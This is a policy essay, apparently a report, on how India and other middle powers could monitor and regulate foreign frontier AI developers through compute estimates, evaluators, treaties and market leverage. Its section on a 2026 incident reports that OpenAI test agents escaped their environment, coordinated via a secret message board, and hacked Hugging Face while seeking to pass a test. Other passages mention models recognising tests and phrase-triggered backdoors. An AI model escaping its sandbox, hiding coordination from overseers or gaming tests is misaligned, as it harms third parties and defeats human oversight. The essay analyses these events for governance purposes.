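The participating countries would not need matching laws. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) examined 327 policy documents from the African Union, the G20 and two Asian and Pacific groupings, ASEAN and APEC, and found that governments often pursue the same goal by different legal means. To reduce bias, for example, APEC promotes supervised trials of new rules, while the African Union calls for data that represent African cultures. The documents show what governments intended, so they are weak evidence that the different methods work equally well. Still, India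 could accept a risk assessment that a developer had written for South Korea without copying the Korean law.

The technical work that looks powerless now could also shape a later treaty, if Chatham House researchers are right. As Schwab and colleagues summarise their view, they think meaningful global coordination will become possible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where there are existing institutions to build on.

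Nuclear safety offers a precedent. In 1985 the IAEA published voluntary guidelines on which nuclear accidents a country should report to its neighbours and what it should tell them. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet government was slow to tell other countries. Governments adopted a binding convention on early notification that September, using the guidelines as a starting point. The Soviet Union and the United States both signed it.

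That convention was relatively easy for governments to accept because it required them to report accidents but didn't regulate their reactors. An AI treaty that required countries to report when an agent escaped and reached foreign systems might succeed for the same reason. A treaty that limited model training would be much harder to agree on. Governments could start on the reporting rules now by defining which escapes count, how soon a country must report them, and which agency in each country should receive the warning.

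## What an outside government can see before a model is released

Under rules on reporting escaped AI agents, a government would learn about a dangerous model only after the model had done something wrong. Researchers disagree about how much a government can learn earlier, while a foreign developer is still building the model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, was optimistic because frontier training needs "huge, visible, expensive infrastructure" and chips from a supply chain with fewer companies than the one for nuclear material. According to Schwab and colleagues, Chatham House researchers see private companies' control of data on what models can do as a basic obstacle to international coordination. Belfield is right about buildings and chips, but companies do control most of the information about what happens inside the buildings.

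### Chips and data centres

A data centre for frontier AI can take almost two years to build and is hard to hide. Epoch AI keeps a public database of these sites, and its *Methodology* explains how it finds and measures them. News reports, company announcements and social media posts usually give a rough location. Researchers then search satellite images for three features that warehouses rarely have together: large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Free, low-resolution images show when a company clears the land and puts on the roofs, but images sharp enough to count the fans on the cooling units cost money.

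Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so a data centre's cooling capacity limits how much power its computers can use. Epoch AI estimates that capacity from the type, size and number of cooling units. Local permits can be used to check the estimates. American data centres normally need air quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications often include blueprints and the number of buildings planned. For one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI's model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

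Epoch AI thinks that about 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but some errors are larger. Its researchers once misidentified the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious external fans, so Epoch's cooling model doesn't cover them.

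When Epoch AI does not know which chips a site contains, it infers them from its estimates of which companies own which chips. It assumes that a chip goes into use about three months after it is sold. Sales figures could therefore give a foreign government a little warning that a company is expanding, but they would not reveal what the company plans to train.

An Indian ministry could do this work with a small team and would not need anyone's permission. It could also buy commercial analysis. SemiAnalysis, a research company, sells a data centre model that relies partly on satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

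Coverage is a bigger problem than accuracy. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States. Researchers can also study Chinese sites, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November report on a Huawei data centre in Horinger. But many governments publish fewer permits than American ones do. Even at a well-documented site, outsiders may not know who is using the computers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and they often keep the arrangements for particular buildings secret.

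### A worked estimate

The computation in a training run is approximately the number of chips multiplied by the maximum operations each can perform per second, the utilisation and the length of the run. Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that the developer achieves in practice.

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the computing capacity of Google's Omaha site at the equivalent of 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can perform up to 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second at the 8-bit precision that Epoch AI believes most frontier developers use for training. Suppose Google used the whole site for 90 days at 30 percent utilisation:

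199,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 9 × 10^26 FLOP

The utilisation and the length of the run are assumptions. Varying them, along with the site's capacity and the share of it in use, gives a wide range:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site capacity (H100 equivalents) | 142,000 | 199,000 | 279,000 |
| Share of the site in use for the run | Half | All | All |
| Utilisation | 20% | 30% | 40% |
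| Length of the run | 60 days | 90 days | 120 days |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.5 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^27 |

The capacity range uses Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 for power and excludes any error in identifying the chips. The highest result is about fifteen times the lowest, but all three exceed 10^26. A government could therefore be fairly confident that the site is large enough to train a model above the Californian and South Korean thresholds.

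It could not conclude that anyone had done so. Epoch AI marks Google DeepMind's use of the site as "speculative", and Google might use much of it to answer customers' requests. The site probably has four types of Google chip, which would be awkward to combine in one run. But a developer can spread a run over several sites, so an estimate based on one building could be much too low for the whole model.

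A model's parameter count and number of training tokens give a far better estimate of its training compute, as with DeepSeek-V3, but only if the developer publishes both numbers. Developers of closed models generally don't. No public estimate of training compute appears to exist for any closed frontier model released in 2026. A foreign regulator that uses a compute threshold therefore has to rely on the developer's own figure, or on an estimate that could be several times too high or too low.

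### Training runs

Satellite images cannot show what the chips are computing. A site training a new model looks much like one running an old model for millions of users, because both use a lot of power.

Legal notices would be more informative, but few governments receive them. Developers that sell in the EU have to notify the AI Office about their largest models, but they don't have to tell India or Canada. The US government also required notice of the largest training runs under a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Belfield, writing while the order was in force, hoped such notices would develop into risk assessments that developers had to submit before training. He observed that until shortly before then, governments learned about new frontier models from public announcements or from companies that chose to tell them, and most governments still do.

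Developers do not announce every model they train. In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not intend to release. It disclosed these dates in late August, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), because one of the models had attacked another company.

### Use inside the company

Developers use new models internally for weeks or months before release, and outsiders learn about this mainly from reports that the developers help to shape. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave the non-profit evaluator access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published a joint report in May that included non-public information only where the companies had approved its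 disclosure. A foreign government could learn from the joint report what kinds of risk existed across several companies about two months earlier, but not everything METR had seen.

Foreign governments do not receive the summaries of internal risk that SB 53 requires. From January 2027, however, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and legislature an annual report containing anonymised, combined information on critical safety incidents. Foreign officials could use these reports to see whether incidents were becoming more common, but not to find out which developer to question.

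An employee might reveal much more. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to California's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It doesn't cover reports to foreign governments, so an engineer who wrote to the Indian government could not count on the act's protection. The AI Office's whistleblower channel gives the EU a source of information, and other governments could set up similar channels, but none of them can stop a Californian employer from dismissing someone who uses one.

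### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of several models with reduced safeguards. Agents got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said that the main culprit was an internal research model and that the agents were looking for ways to pass the test. The dates show how long an outside government had to wait for each piece of information:

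| Date | What happened | What other governments could learn from public sources |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | An AI agent had carried it out, but not whose |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack | Nothing new |
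| 21 July | OpenAI announced its involvement | The developer's name and a preliminary account |
| 5 August | OpenAI gave a presentation at Black Hat, a security conference | The agents had worked together through a secret message board |
| 26 August | OpenAI and independent researchers published detailed reports | A full technical account, including the warning signs that OpenAI had missed |

A government therefore waited ten days from the start of the attack to learn which company was responsible, and 46 days for a full account. The victim, Hugging Face, provided the first information in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which described an intrusion by an autonomous agent system and said that some internal datasets and credentials had been exposed. The OECD's public incident monitor had an entry, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), by 20 July. Thailand's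 cyber agency relayed the company's account the next day in ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026). If Hugging Face had missed the attack, as many victims of AI agents have, or not disclosed it, the OECD and the Thai agency would have had nothing to pass on.

A strict reporting deadline would not have helped much during the attack, because OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, it found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that this had already been done. Reporting would have been more useful in the weeks before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving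 their test environments, and had failed to act on others. A duty to report near misses, like the one Britain plans, might have brought these signs to a regulator in June, but only if the team that noticed them had told the people responsible for reporting. OpenAI says the leaders handling a related security problem in early July did not know about the message board.

Early disclosures can also be incomplete. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) referred to a "pre-release model" and did not mention the signs from May. A week later it added that the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. OpenAI asked two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to independently examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A foreign government therefore has to rely mostly on OpenAI's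 own report for what happened in May and June.

There may be many more incidents that foreign governments know little about. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations, and the count depends on what the state regards as an incident. A court case could force OpenAI to disclose records that no foreign regulator outside the EU could demand.

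### The decision to release

Just before release, the developer knows the most about a model, and outsiders are about to learn some of it. Most large developers publish a system card, which describes a new model's abilities, safety test results and safeguards. Some also publish risk reports, which assess the danger from a company's models more broadly and can cover internal use.

Outside specialists may see a model earlier. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. The GPT-5 tests covered risks including deception, cyberattacks and the planning of laboratory work. But the results usually become public only when the model does. Apollo Research is a group that tests whether models deceive their developers. Its *Scheming research* lists the group's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, which included pre-release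 versions but is dated 9 July 2026, the day OpenAI released the model. A government that relied on this assessment could not have warned banks or hospitals before the model was available to them. A government with its own testing institute may learn more in advance, if the developer agrees.

SB 53 makes these documents more useful abroad because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Indian officials can read the report a developer publishes under the act, compare it with the system card and ask the developer about any differences. But they cannot enforce the act, and a report written for California is unlikely to cover whether the safeguards work in Hindi.

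Taken together, the four stages look like this from abroad:

| Stage | What a foreign government can learn | From whom | How late | How reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Location, power and rough computing capacity | Epoch AI, satellite images, permits and company statements | Often months before a site opens | Power usually within a factor of 1.4, but the user is often unknown |
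| Training runs | Whether a site could support a very large run | Inference from the hardware, and later the developer | Details at release or afterwards, if at all | Estimates can span a factor of fifteen |
| Use inside the company | General findings on risk, and some incidents | Developers, METR, victims and occasionally employees | Days to months | Developers control much of the evidence |
| Decision to release | Abilities, test results and safeguards | System cards, SB 53 reports and outside evaluators | Usually on the day of release | Detailed, but mostly the developer's own account |

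### Evaluators inside the companies

After the Hugging Face incident, Apollo Research argued that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have prevented it. The model was for internal use, and the danger arose much earlier. Apollo added in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. It proposed placing outside researchers, called embedded evaluators, in the company with roughly the access of an employee. Apollo wanted to do this work itself, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the incident supports its argument.

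Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to embed evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Anthropic has gone further so far. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that the six METR employees have office space, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public.

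Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker terms. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, needs approval to publish. Accenture, a consulting company, had a joint business group with Anthropic before becoming an evaluator, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. This rule seems sensible, especially for foreign governments, which have no other way to check the evaluator's work.

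OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. The details support him, since OpenAI offers access to "some of the same internal resources" its researchers have, depending on the evaluation. METR's first assessment covers one large training run, and Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own staff.

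Apollo's terms also let it publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The fact that an OpenAI team had noticed the agents in May is the kind of thing an evaluator might hear from staff. If OpenAI refused to confirm such a fact, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. A careful foreign regulator would then at least know where to ask further questions.

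### Who receives the findings

None of the reported terms gives a foreign government more than the public gets. In an earlier pilot, the public got much less than the developer did. METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. The evaluators expect later evaluations to be more transparent.

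Embedded evaluators will also do little to help governments apply compute thresholds. Anthropic gives commercial sensitivity as a reason for showing compute and training information to evaluators instead of publishing it. But METR could presumably confirm that a model was trained with more than 10^26 operations without giving the exact figure, and a government could ask Anthropic to allow this.

The EU could demand the underlying documents from a developer under its AI Act. India has no such power, but it could refuse to buy a model for public services unless it receives the evaluators' full report. A developer would be more likely to agree if a small, secure team at the IndiaAI Safety Institute received the report and promised not to circulate it. Until governments negotiate this kind of access, embedding will improve their knowledge mainly by making public reports more trustworthy.

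### Verifying training compute

Governments can also narrow the gap by checking the hardware directly, instead of relying on what a developer says about its training runs. Belfield suggested starting with a register that gives each advanced chip a unique identity, followed by random audits and anonymised reports on how the largest data centres use their chips. He also described a proposal to send a mathematical challenge to randomly selected chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing.

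*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that taps a data centre's network connections and records the traffic for later checking. It is meant for parties that don't trust each other, so neither has to accept hardware that only the other controls. The evidence could help an inspector check a developer's account of what its computers did. But the method works only at data centres that inspectors know about.

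Satellite monitoring is better at finding hidden sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes combining monitoring of training runs above a set amount of computation with satellite and thermal images that governments collect themselves. Middle powers with satellites, such as India, France and Japan, could contribute images without help from the United States or China. They would find a new gigawatt site much more easily than many small ones.

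Neither approach is ready for a treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that proposals for international control depend on tools that don't yet exist in a form governments could use. These include on-chip meters for counting computation, and mathematical proof that a training run followed the rules. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies the methods for verifying and enforcing an agreement but assesses only their technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, which are likely to be harder for a middle power to overcome. For example, an Indian inspector cannot attach a device to a data centre in Texas unless the United States agrees.

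To give countries a reason to agree, Belfield proposed letting them import chips only if they accepted oversight. That would give power mainly to the countries that control the chip supply. India, however, has authority over data centres on its territory, including those that American companies are building. It could require the largest ones to report how much of their capacity goes to training and for which developer. Such reports would cover only a small part of the world's frontier training, but Indian engineers could use them to test verification methods before countries agreed on a treaty.

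## What a large engineering workforce adds

India has millions of engineers who could work on verification methods or model tests, but very few have measured whether a model is dangerous. "AI workforce" covers at least four groups. Software engineers write and maintain programs. Machine-learning engineers adapt models and run them in products. Frontier researchers work out how to train more capable models, and safety evaluators design tests for dangerous abilities and judge what the results mean.

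### Counting the four groups

India's technology industry employed 5.95 million people in the financial year 2025/26, 2.3 percent more than the year before, according to a review by the industry body Nasscom reported in The Core's *AI dampens tech hiring in India* (2026). That figure includes back offices and call centres. According to *AI and Jobs* (Mishra, Kedia and colleagues, 2026), an official labour survey put employment in computer programming and consultancy at 5.2 million in 2023–24. This comes closer to a count of software engineers, but it still includes managers and sales staff and leaves out programmers who work for banks or factories.

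The staffing company Quess Corp estimated in June 2026 that India had 920,000 AI professionals. According to Free Press Journal's *India's AI workforce reaches 9.2 lakh*, only 257,000 were in core AI roles, while the rest had jobs with AI "embedded" in them. Nasscom's *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026) reports more than 2 million professionals "upskilled in AI", which could include people who took a short course.

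The best international comparison covers researchers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses data from Zeki, a company that identifies AI authors and inventors outside China from their papers, datasets and models. In the table below, the number of PhD holders is the first column multiplied by the second.

| Country | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Share with a PhD | PhD holders | Net migration per month |
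|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | 42.0% | 92,600 | +26.0 |
| India | 50,460 | 18.5% | 9,300 | −16.9 |
| Germany | 48,520 | 25.8% | 12,500 | −2.4 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | 51.1% | 17,600 | +5.2 |
| Canada | 31,450 | 36.6% | 11,500 | −7.1 |

India is second in the total but last of the five in PhD holders. A PhD is only a rough sign of research training, and some excellent researchers don't have one. But citations show a similar gap. Of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, four had authors in India, nine in Britain and 46 in the United States. Very few of the people in the table work on frontier models.

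According to ETV Bharat, India does best on a LinkedIn index of AI skills, which appear on Indian members' profiles at three times the global average rate. Members write their own profiles, so the index is a better measure of interest in AI than of ability to test it.

Nobody appears to publish a count of safety evaluators in India. Worldwide, probably hundreds of people did technical AI safety research full time in 2025. Quess found that 26 percent of Indian demand for AI staff was for governance, evaluation, quality assurance and running AI systems, but most of these jobs involve checking that a company's product works reliably. Someone who does that well can build test software and read logs, which an institute needs, but may not know how to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

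### Staffing an evaluation institute

The British institute has just over 100 technical staff. India could match that by hiring one in every 2,500 of the people Quess counts in core AI roles. Its workforce is therefore large enough, and the difficulty is finding the right people and persuading them to work for the government.

The UK AI Security Institute's job advertisement *Misuse Red Team* gives an idea of who does this work. The team attacks the safeguards of frontier models and tells the developers what it finds. It wanted people who had trained, tested or studied large language models themselves, ideally with publications at leading conferences. The advertisement distinguishes research scientists, who choose the questions, design the experiments and are responsible for the conclusions, from research engineers, who build the systems needed for the experiments. India has many people who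 could learn the research engineer's job fairly quickly, but far fewer who could do the research scientist's.

The pay ranged from £65,000 to £145,000, and at the top level nearly half was a special allowance on top of the civil service salary. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) reports that the institute also needed exceptions from normal hiring rules because the science department could not find the skills elsewhere in government. India would not have to match London salaries, but it would have to compete with the engineering centres that foreign companies run in Bengaluru and Hyderabad. SocialTalent's *India's AI Talent Shortage* lists these centres among the reasons that Indian IT firms struggle to keep experienced AI staff. SocialTalent works in recruitment and has an interest in describing a shortage, but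 a government department with fixed pay scales would probably find it even harder than these firms to keep such staff.

Even a well-funded institute can lose senior staff. By late November 2026, the AI Security Institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, described two of the people it quoted as the institute's former chief scientist and former research director. An institute with only a few senior researchers could lose much of its judgement if two of them left.

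A large home workforce helps with security clearance. The British institute can hire almost any nationality for technical roles, but the lower levels of security vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. If India set similar rules, engineers who had spent their careers in Pune would meet them easily, but researchers returning from California might not. Indian clearance might not satisfy the US government, though. Its June 2026 order excluded all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, whatever clearance they held.

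India could also borrow engineers when it needs them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) argues that the US government could not afford to keep hundreds of specialists at market salaries, and that the most current expertise is mostly outside government. It proposes arranging in advance to bring in experts during a crisis. This would suit India, where an institute with 30 permanent staff could call on a few hundred vetted engineers from universities and companies after an incident like the intrusions by AI agents. The permanent staff would have to keep borrowed engineers away from models that the engineers' employers sold or depended on.

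More staff would not stop models from learning to recognise tests, a problem that Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, raised in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). If a model recognises a test, having a thousand engineers run it would only repeat the misleading result, so an institute needs a few people who can invent a better test.

### Bargaining power

India's engineers might also make developers more willing to cooperate with its government. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced Indian offices in 2025 and have described India as their second-largest market by users. But neither company trains its leading models in India, and many Indian users pay little or nothing. In November 2025, OpenAI began giving away a year of its cheapest paid plan there. A developer would want to keep those users for the future, but losing them would not cause an immediate financial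 crisis.

The engineering centres give India less influence over AI developers than their size suggests. Multinational companies had more than 1,700 of them in India in 2024, with about 1.9 million staff. CNA's *As AI reshapes entry-level jobs, India's IT industry grapples* (2026) reports that the centres are taking on more complex work. Most belong to banks, retailers and manufacturers, which are the developers' customers. If India tried to get test results from Anthropic by obstructing a bank's centre in Hyderabad, it would hurt the bank rather than Anthropic.

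Google is an exception, because it trains frontier models and has large engineering offices in India, including an AI research team in Bengaluru. The Indian government could ask Google for a closer testing relationship and might get one. It could hardly threaten to close the offices, since Google could move much of the work abroad and Indian engineers would lose their jobs.

India can't withhold its engineers the way a government can refuse to export a mineral it controls, because Google and OpenAI can hire them directly, in Bengaluru or California, without the Indian government's permission. The workforce therefore gives the government a reason to be consulted but very little bargaining power.

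Indian IT companies may have more influence than their government. They help clients around the world choose AI models and build them into business systems, so developers want their recommendation. If the five largest all put the same clause into their supply contracts, requiring developers to give prompt notice of serious incidents and major model updates, developers would find it hard to reject. The government could encourage this by first requiring the clause in its own IT contracts. But the companies compete for early access to new models, and each would be tempted to drop the clause to get it.

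### Indians inside frontier developers

Many Indian nationals work for frontier developers in the United States, but they have strong legal reasons not to pass information to the Indian government. Their employment contracts forbid them to disclose confidential information, and under a US law of 1996, anyone who steals trade secrets to benefit a foreign government faces up to 15 years in prison. California's whistleblower protection does not cover reports to the Indian government. Employees on work visas could also lose the right to stay in the country if they lost their jobs. An Indian official who asked such an employee for the results of an internal test would put that person at risk and give the US government a good reason to restrict access for all Indian nationals.

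Emigration of AI talent from India is hard to measure, and estimates differ widely. Zeki's data show an average net loss of 16.9 people a month, a figure that ETV Bharat described as large without giving the unit. That is about 200 people a year, or 0.4 percent of India's AI authors and inventors, though it was still the largest net loss of any country in the data. *India tops in AI hiring but trails in talent retention* reports a net loss in 2024 of 1.55 AI professionals for every 10,000 LinkedIn members. LinkedIn has well over 100 million members in India, so this rate would mean a loss of more than 15,000 people. Most of the difference between the two estimates must come from who counts as AI talent.

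Even the smaller number could matter. If the 200 include most of the Indians who could lead an evaluation team, India loses much of what an institute needs, but Zeki's figures don't show whether they do. The flow to the United States has slowed, however, with the US net gain from all countries falling from a peak of about 325 people a month in 2022 to 26 in 2025.

The legitimate way to benefit from this experience is to hire developers' former employees. They can't reveal secrets, but they know how developers organise testing, which internal records exist and which answers from a company should raise suspicion. The British institute advertises that its staff include alumni of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. India would have to change its usual practice to do the same, because it does not allow dual citizenship, and emigrants who have become American citizens generally can't hold Indian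 government posts without a special exemption. An institute at a university, or one with its own hiring rules, could offer them fellowships instead.

### What engineers can find in open-weight models

Engineers need no invitation to study an open-weight model, and this is where India's numbers help most. Suppose that a team tests a model in all 22 languages that the Indian constitution lists, with 200 prompts for each of five kinds of harm. That makes 22,000 answers. AI judges are unreliable in some languages, so the team has two people read each answer for two minutes:

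22,000 × 2 × 2 minutes ≈ 1,470 hours

One reviewer who spoke all 22 languages would need about 37 weeks. Forty-four reviewers, two for each language, could finish in under a week. Few other countries could assemble such a team as easily, and no frontier developer has much commercial reason to do it for Santali or Bodo.

Engineers can go further by working on the model itself. They can retrain it on a few hundred examples to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. They can record the numbers the model computes internally while it answers, and use them to train a simple program that detects whether the model distinguishes a test from real use. Users of a closed model can't do this because they see only the answers. When a developer publishes a new version, the team can repeat these tests and report what changed.

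Even with the full weights, engineers can't reliably reconstruct the training data or learn what the developer's own tests found. A developer, or someone who tampered with the data, could train a model to write insecure code only when a prompt contains a particular phrase. Testers who never try that phrase might never see the fault. Engineers may find such a backdoor, but they can't yet certify that a model has none. The British institute lists backdoors among its current research projects, and India's security services have reason to study them in Chinese models.

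### An export industry that depends on foreign models

A large engineering workforce also affects what the government is willing to do. Nasscom expected the technology industry to earn $315 billion in revenue in 2025/26, mostly from clients abroad, and estimated its AI revenue at $10 billion to $12 billion. Much of the AI work relies on foreign models, so these firms could lose contracts if a law delayed the launch of those models in India.

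This gives the government a good reason to avoid broad or slow rules, but a weaker reason to avoid asking a handful of developers for documents they already produce for California or the EU, since that would hardly delay a launch. The industry is organised and has regular access to ministers, while the people who would benefit from better testing mostly don't know it. The government may therefore give the cost to exporters more weight than it deserves.

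However, Indian IT firms have traditionally hired large numbers of graduates for routine coding and testing, which AI models now do well. According to a white paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, summarised in webindia123's *AI could change how young employees start their careers in India* (2026), AI is expected to change junior employees' responsibilities even where it does not eliminate their jobs. CNA reported in October that the biggest firms were hiring far fewer graduates. A government with millions of graduates looking for work would find it hard to leave AI to other countries.

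### ICRIER's survey of IT firms

The most detailed evidence on these jobs comes from the Indian Council for Research on International Economic Relations (ICRIER), a think tank in Delhi. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Mishra and colleagues surveyed 651 people at 620 IT firms in ten cities. They asked how employment had changed at each level over the previous 24 months:

| Level | Firms reporting a fall | No change | Firms reporting a rise |
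|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 55% | 10% | 35% |
| Middle | 25% | 33% | 42% |
| Senior | 14% | 82% | 4% |

This question did not mention AI, but Mint's *AI is crushing these job roles first* (2026) reported that 55 percent of firms had cut entry-level hiring because AI had automated routine tasks. Some firms probably did cut hiring for that reason, but others may have done so because growth slowed after the pandemic boom. On a separate question about AI's effect on hiring, 65 percent said they were hiring fewer people because of it, and 24 percent said they were hiring more.

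The survey recorded the direction of change but not its size, so a firm that lost five junior staff counts the same as one that lost five thousand. Large firms did worse. Among those with revenue of at least 500 crore rupees (5 billion rupees), 60 percent reported a fall at entry level and only 20 percent a rise. The total loss of junior jobs could therefore be greater than the overall percentages suggest.

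About one in ten of the people approached took part, and the researchers acknowledge that the sample is "not fully representative". OpenAI supported the study and helped to conceive it. ICRIER says it accepts no corporate funding that comes with a mandate at odds with its research agenda, and the results are not uniformly favourable to AI, but OpenAI had an interest in the findings. The fieldwork also ended before most of the models of 2026 came out.

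Mishra and colleagues conclude that AI has slowed hiring without reducing total employment, which is consistent with Nasscom's figure of 2.3 percent growth. They base their prediction that AI will eventually create more jobs than it destroys mainly on economic theory and the effects of earlier technologies, which the survey could not test.

Job losses may lead the government to act on AI without improving its oversight of frontier models. The obvious response is training, which would help graduates but would not show whether a new model can break into a power grid. NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025), from the government's think tank, argues that technology jobs could grow to 10 million if India acts strategically, and identifies weak computer science education and a shortage of AI talent as obstacles.

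Hiring fewer beginners also affects oversight in the longer term. CNA's experts warned that firms that stop hiring them will later run short of experienced workers. Some of those beginners would have become the security specialists and machine-learning engineers an institute would want to recruit in 2032. The survey already shows a narrow base of expertise. Sixty-eight percent of firms wanted more staff skilled in prompting and generative AI, but few wanted people who could operate large language models. Mishra and colleagues infer from this that few of the firms are building foundation models.

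### Where people are scarce and where they are not

ThePrint (2026) describes a gap between the scale of India's AI activity and the policy institutions around it. The gap has different causes in different parts of oversight, and hiring would close only some of it:

| Task | Main shortage in India |
|---|---|
| Testing open-weight models in Indian languages | Money and organisation, since the people and the models are available |
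| Finding and fixing weak security in Indian firms | Experienced security staff, and firms willing to pay for them |
| Designing tests for dangerous abilities | Evaluators and senior researchers |
| Testing closed models before release | Access first, then evaluators with clearance |
| Checking a developer's training records and internal incidents | Legal power or a contract |
| Making a developer fix a model | Legal power |

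Evaluators are worth training even before they have access to closed models. Someone who has spent two years testing open-weight models can start testing a closed one the day a developer grants access, which matters because some developers have given outside testers only days.

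## Whether rules can be enforced against a company abroad

Once engineers have found a fault in a foreign model, their government still needs a way to make the developer fix it. A parliament can write a law that covers a company in California, but American courts do not normally collect another government's fines. For example, data protection authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined Clearview AI, an American company that sells face recognition software, more than €90 million in total for gathering Europeans' photographs from the internet. Clearview says it has no office or customers in the EU, and it has resisted paying.

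Frontier developers are easier to put pressure on because they have customers in these countries and want more.

### The market-access argument

The argument that a middle power can use those customers to make a developer comply has three premises:

1. the market is worth more to the developer than the cost of complying;
2. the developer cannot cheaply serve that market with a separate version; and
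3. the developer's home state will not retaliate.

One government's rule can change a model for everyone if the country's market is valuable enough to the developer, a separate local version would be expensive to make, and the developer's home state does not retaliate. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, called this the "Brussels effect" because the EU has often spread its rules this way. If the market is worth too little, the developer leaves. If a separate version is cheap to make, the developer changes only what it sells locally, which may still protect local users. If the home state retaliates, the government may have to drop the rule.

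### What a market is worth

Suppose a developer earns €100 million a year in a medium-sized country and keeps €40 million after paying to run its models there. It would probably agree to spend €2 million a year on a domestic representative and incident reports. But suppose the country made it delay a new model worldwide for an extra month of tests, and the delay cost it 1 percent of its €20 billion worldwide revenue. The developer would lose €200 million, five times what it keeps from the country each year, so it would do better to leave. These figures are invented, but a country with a modest market can probably ask for information much more safely than it can ask for a delay.

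Canada's Online News Act of 2023 required the largest platforms to pay publishers for the news they carried. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, but Meta stopped showing news in Canada. Even a large market can lose access to a product. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a Llama model that could process images, complaining that European regulation was unpredictable.

India's leverage over developers depends largely on how much they hope to earn there later. Even so, a developer might resist an Indian requirement that costs little to meet if it expected thirty other countries to adopt slightly different versions.

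### Same model, different paperwork

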